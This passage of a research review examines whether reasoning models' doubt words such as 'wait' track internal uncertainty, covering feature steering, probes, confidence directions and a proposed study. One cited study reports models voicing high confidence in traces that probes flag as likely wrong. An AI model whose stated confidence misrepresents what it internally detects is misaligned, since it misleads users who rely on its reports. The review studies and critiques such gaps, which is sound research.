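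The researchers found that the features that promote "wait" were mostly active around backtracking and on words such as "wait" and "but" themselves. The features that suppress it were active in more varied places, including passages where the model concluded, returned to an earlier step or expressed uncertainty. A model can therefore express doubt in a state that makes "wait" less likely. If the word were a plain sign of doubt, the promoting features should be active in doubtful passages and the suppressing features in confident ones.

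They tested the features' causal effects by steering the model while it looked for three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its original approach, finished its answer, repeated "I don't know how many", or claimed to remember something about "Goldlerian Numbers", which don't exist. Strengthening a promoting feature often produced only "wait wait wait". All of these continuations came from one prompt, so they show that the features can have these effects, but not how regularly.

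A broader test covered 100 competition problems, on which the unsteered model was right 81% of the time. The researchers strengthened one feature at a time over the first 100 tokens. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% with each of three features that suppress "wait", but fell to 61% with one that promotes it. All four features made the typical response 21% to 45% longer, whether they suppressed "wait" or promoted it.

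These experiments show that the state before "wait" affects the reasoning that follows. They can't show how much of that state is uncertainty, because Troitskii and colleagues selected features only by their effect on the word. A feature that represents doubt but leads to "I'm not sure" instead of "wait" might not appear on either list.

### A mutual-information curve from one problem

Kim and colleagues tried to show more directly that expressing doubt brings a model's activations closer to the right answer. At each token, they estimated the mutual information between the last layer's activation and the activation for the correct answer. Their evidence is one trace from each of two models on a single AIME24 problem, about the smallest sphere that can hold certain boxes. Qwen3-8B-Base failed to solve the problem. A version trained on the 800 LIMO traces, which contain many doubt words, also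 went wrong at first but recovered.

In the base model, the estimate dropped almost to zero soon after the mistake. In the trained model it stayed higher, with peaks in passages such as "Wait, let me check". It didn't rise at a "Hmm" that expressed no doubt. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the expression of doubt matters, not the word itself.

Two traces are too little evidence for a general claim. The base model was stuck in a loop, using the same identity at step 245 as at step 8, so a low value could reflect repetition rather than a lack of doubt. The models also differ in training, not only in what they wrote.

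The label "mutual information" is also doubtful here. With a single problem, the right answer $Y$ never varies, so its entropy is zero and

$$I(h; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h) = 0$$

for any activation $h$. The curve must therefore measure something else, probably a kind of similarity between two activations. Similarity to the answer could rise because the model is checking a value close to the correct one, whether or not it doubts it. Repeating the analysis on hundreds of problems, with several failed and several recovered traces for each, would show whether the peaks really go with doubt.

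### Stated confidence and probes

Several studies compare activations with a model's stated confidence instead of its doubt words. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* asked models for the probability that their answer would be correct, once before answering and once after. Probes used the activations at the end of each request. The table gives AUROCs for predicting correctness, averaged over five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

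| | Probe's lead over stated confidence, before answering | Probe's lead, after answering | Probe before answering | Distilled predictor | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The "distilled predictor" reads the activation from before the answer, but it is trained to predict the output of the probe that reads the later activation. By the paper's calculation, it recovers 66.1% of the AUROC gap between the early and late probes in factual recall, 58.5% in logical reasoning and 31.7% in mathematics, although the averages in the table would give 58%, 72% and 53%. The paper presents this as a way to estimate confidence with little computation. The result also shows that much of what the late probe detects is predictable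 before the model has written any of its answer, and the difficulty of the question is an obvious candidate for that predictable part. The distilled predictors worked on new datasets in the same subject but did much worse when tested on a different subject.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. A linear probe predicted whether a reasoning trace was correct with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for a classifier using surface features of the text. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 in wrong traces and 4.87 in correct ones. The researchers conclude that models detect their own errors internally but still express confidence in them.

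The phrase "error awareness" goes beyond this evidence. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.79 at the first step, when many of the errors had probably not happened yet. Yuan and colleagues also tried and failed to use the probe to pick the best of several attempts. Attempts at the same question all have the same difficulty, so a probe that mainly measures difficulty would fail at this task. They also failed to correct errors by steering, patching or asking the model to correct itself. Patching made the output incoherent, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether the model uses the signal.

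Training also explains part of such gaps, as a study of a different hidden variable shows. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) classified requests by the help they need from outside tools: whether a request requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. Unlike uncertainty, these properties have correct labels that follow from written definitions. Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests, while the models themselves, given the definitions and four examples, did so for only 54.3% to 69.5%.

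Much of the gap between the probes and the models' own answers comes from learning how the researchers apply their labels, rather than from information that the models have but can't express. A simple classifier that counted words in the request, and never saw an activation, reached 83.3%, and the best text classifier reached 86.0%. These classifiers and the probes had 1,600 labelled examples, while the models had four. Activations beat text by 6.5 to 8.8 points, although the advantage grew to about 20 points or more on requests with misleading wording. Choo and colleagues note that the gap between the probes and the models' answers depends on the prompt and doesn't show that models could never express the labels.

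The same caution applies to uncertainty, where a probe trained on marked answers has a similar advantage over an untrained self-report.

### Changing confidence and watching the words

A correlation between words and activations can come from difficulty, position or training, so a stronger test is to change the activations and count the words. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) did this with three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek distillation.

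The analysis focused on sentences in which a model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. Most of these proposals were repeats. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. The next word after a proposal in the middle of a trace was a backtracking word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" at least half the time, compared with about 2% of the time or less after the last proposal.

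The researchers appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" to each proposal and recorded the model's expected rating. They then computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activation for 100 low ratings from the average for 100 high ratings. Adding or subtracting this direction at the last token of a proposal, without the appended text, changed the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word.

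| | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards low confidence | +0.36 | +0.42 | +0.40 |
| Steering towards high confidence | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.34 |

For comparison, the researchers built a second direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals. This commitment direction changed the probability of backtracking words about as much as the confidence direction did, but it hardly affected the confidence ratings. Its full range of effect on the ratings was 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction. The two directions were also almost at right angles. A model can therefore become more likely to write "wait" with or without a large change in its stated confidence, and readers can't tell from the word alone which has happened.

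Steering also changed longer stretches of reasoning. When the researchers steered towards high confidence from the middle of a trace onwards, the models wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average and proposed an answer about four fewer times, with little loss of accuracy. Steering towards low confidence added 2,511 tokens. Steering towards high confidence from the first token was riskier on hard problems, and it lowered Olmo 3's score on AIME 2026 from 80.8% to 75.8%.

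Adding a confident restatement of the answer after a proposal that would normally lead to backtracking made the models end their reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering did. A neutral sentence produced about 40% to 70% of the restatement's effect, so much of that effect came from adding any sentence at all. Steering did far more to reduce backtracking in the next word, and it was better than hedged wording at making a model reopen a final answer.

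These results are compatible with the failed corrections that Yuan and colleagues report. Their probe predicts whether a trace is right, while the confidence direction comes from the model's own ratings. A signal can also control how often a model rechecks its work without making those checks more accurate.

Without steering, the evidence is more mixed. In all three models, an activation's position along the confidence direction correlated negatively with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46 to −0.68). It also correlated with whether the model stopped at that proposal in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), but not in the DeepSeek distillation (0.00). The models' stated ratings correlated with stopping at only 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within traces. The within-trace figure is hard to interpret because the model always stops at its last proposal, so anything that rises steadily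 during a trace will correlate with stopping.

The confidence direction may also represent how easy a question is, because high ratings probably come more often from easy questions and the direction comes from subtracting one rating group from the other. Directions from five datasets had cosine similarities of at least 0.85, which suggests a general signal, but all the activations came from the end of the same appended sentence, and that alone would make the directions more alike. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering doesn't show how far models use the direction in normal reasoning. They also found traces that ended in resignation, where the model settled on an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem.

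### A study that would settle more

A better study would measure words and activations at every step, compare steps within the same trace, and then change the internal signal. It could start with problems that a model solves in about half its attempts, and collect many attempts at each. Right and wrong traces would then come from the same questions, so question difficulty could not distinguish them.

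Researchers would need to decide in advance how to divide each trace into steps. At each step, human readers, or a judge checked against them, would decide whether the text expresses doubt about the reasoning, whatever words it uses. A probe would score the activation at the end of the previous step, before the model has written any doubt. Researchers could train the probe on confidence ratings collected in separate copies of the trace, so that asking for a rating doesn't disturb the reasoning. As an independent check, they would sample twenty continuations from each step and measure how much the answers vary. They could also plant errors at known steps.

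If $D_{it}$ is 1 when trace $i$ expresses doubt at step $t$, and $U_{i,t-1}$ is the probe's uncertainty score just before it, a suitable model is

$$\log \frac{P(D_{it} = 1)}{P(D_{it} = 0)} = \alpha_i + \beta\, U_{i,t-1} + \gamma\, t$$

Each trace has its own constant $\alpha_i$, which absorbs the difficulty of the problem and the model's general habit of writing "wait". The term $\gamma t$ allows for a steady change over the trace. The coefficient $\beta$ then measures whether doubt appears at the steps where the internal signal is high. In the lighthouse example, $\beta$ would be about zero despite the perfect separation of hard and easy questions.

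A positive $\beta$ could also mean that the probe detects that the model is about to write "wait". To check this, the researchers should look at steps where the sampled answers vary widely but the text that follows expresses no doubt. A probe that detects uncertainty would give these steps high scores, unlike one that only detects upcoming doubt words. They should also test the probe, without retraining, on subjects outside its training data, such as law or chemistry, and compare it with a text classifier trained on the same labels.

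The last part is the intervention. At steps the model treats as sound, the researchers would steer towards uncertainty and record whether the model expresses doubt, rechecks the step or changes its answer. Random directions of the same length would control for general disruption. A direction for question difficulty and one that only promotes "wait" would test the two most likely alternatives. The possible results would mean different things:

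| Words and probe agree within traces | Steering changes the expressed doubt | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The words express a signal that the model uses |
| Yes | No | Both depend on something else, or the probe's direction is not the one the model uses |
| No | Yes | The signal can produce doubt, but other causes dominate in normal reasoning |
| No | No | The words mainly reflect the question or the model's habits |

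The study would be feasible if it sampled continuations from only some of the steps. At R1's overall rate of 0.038 turns per step, finding 1,000 expressions of doubt would take about 26,000 steps, and sampling twenty continuations from every step would mean about 520,000 continuations. Sampling twenty from each of the 1,000 doubtful steps and from an equal number of other steps in the same traces would mean 40,000.
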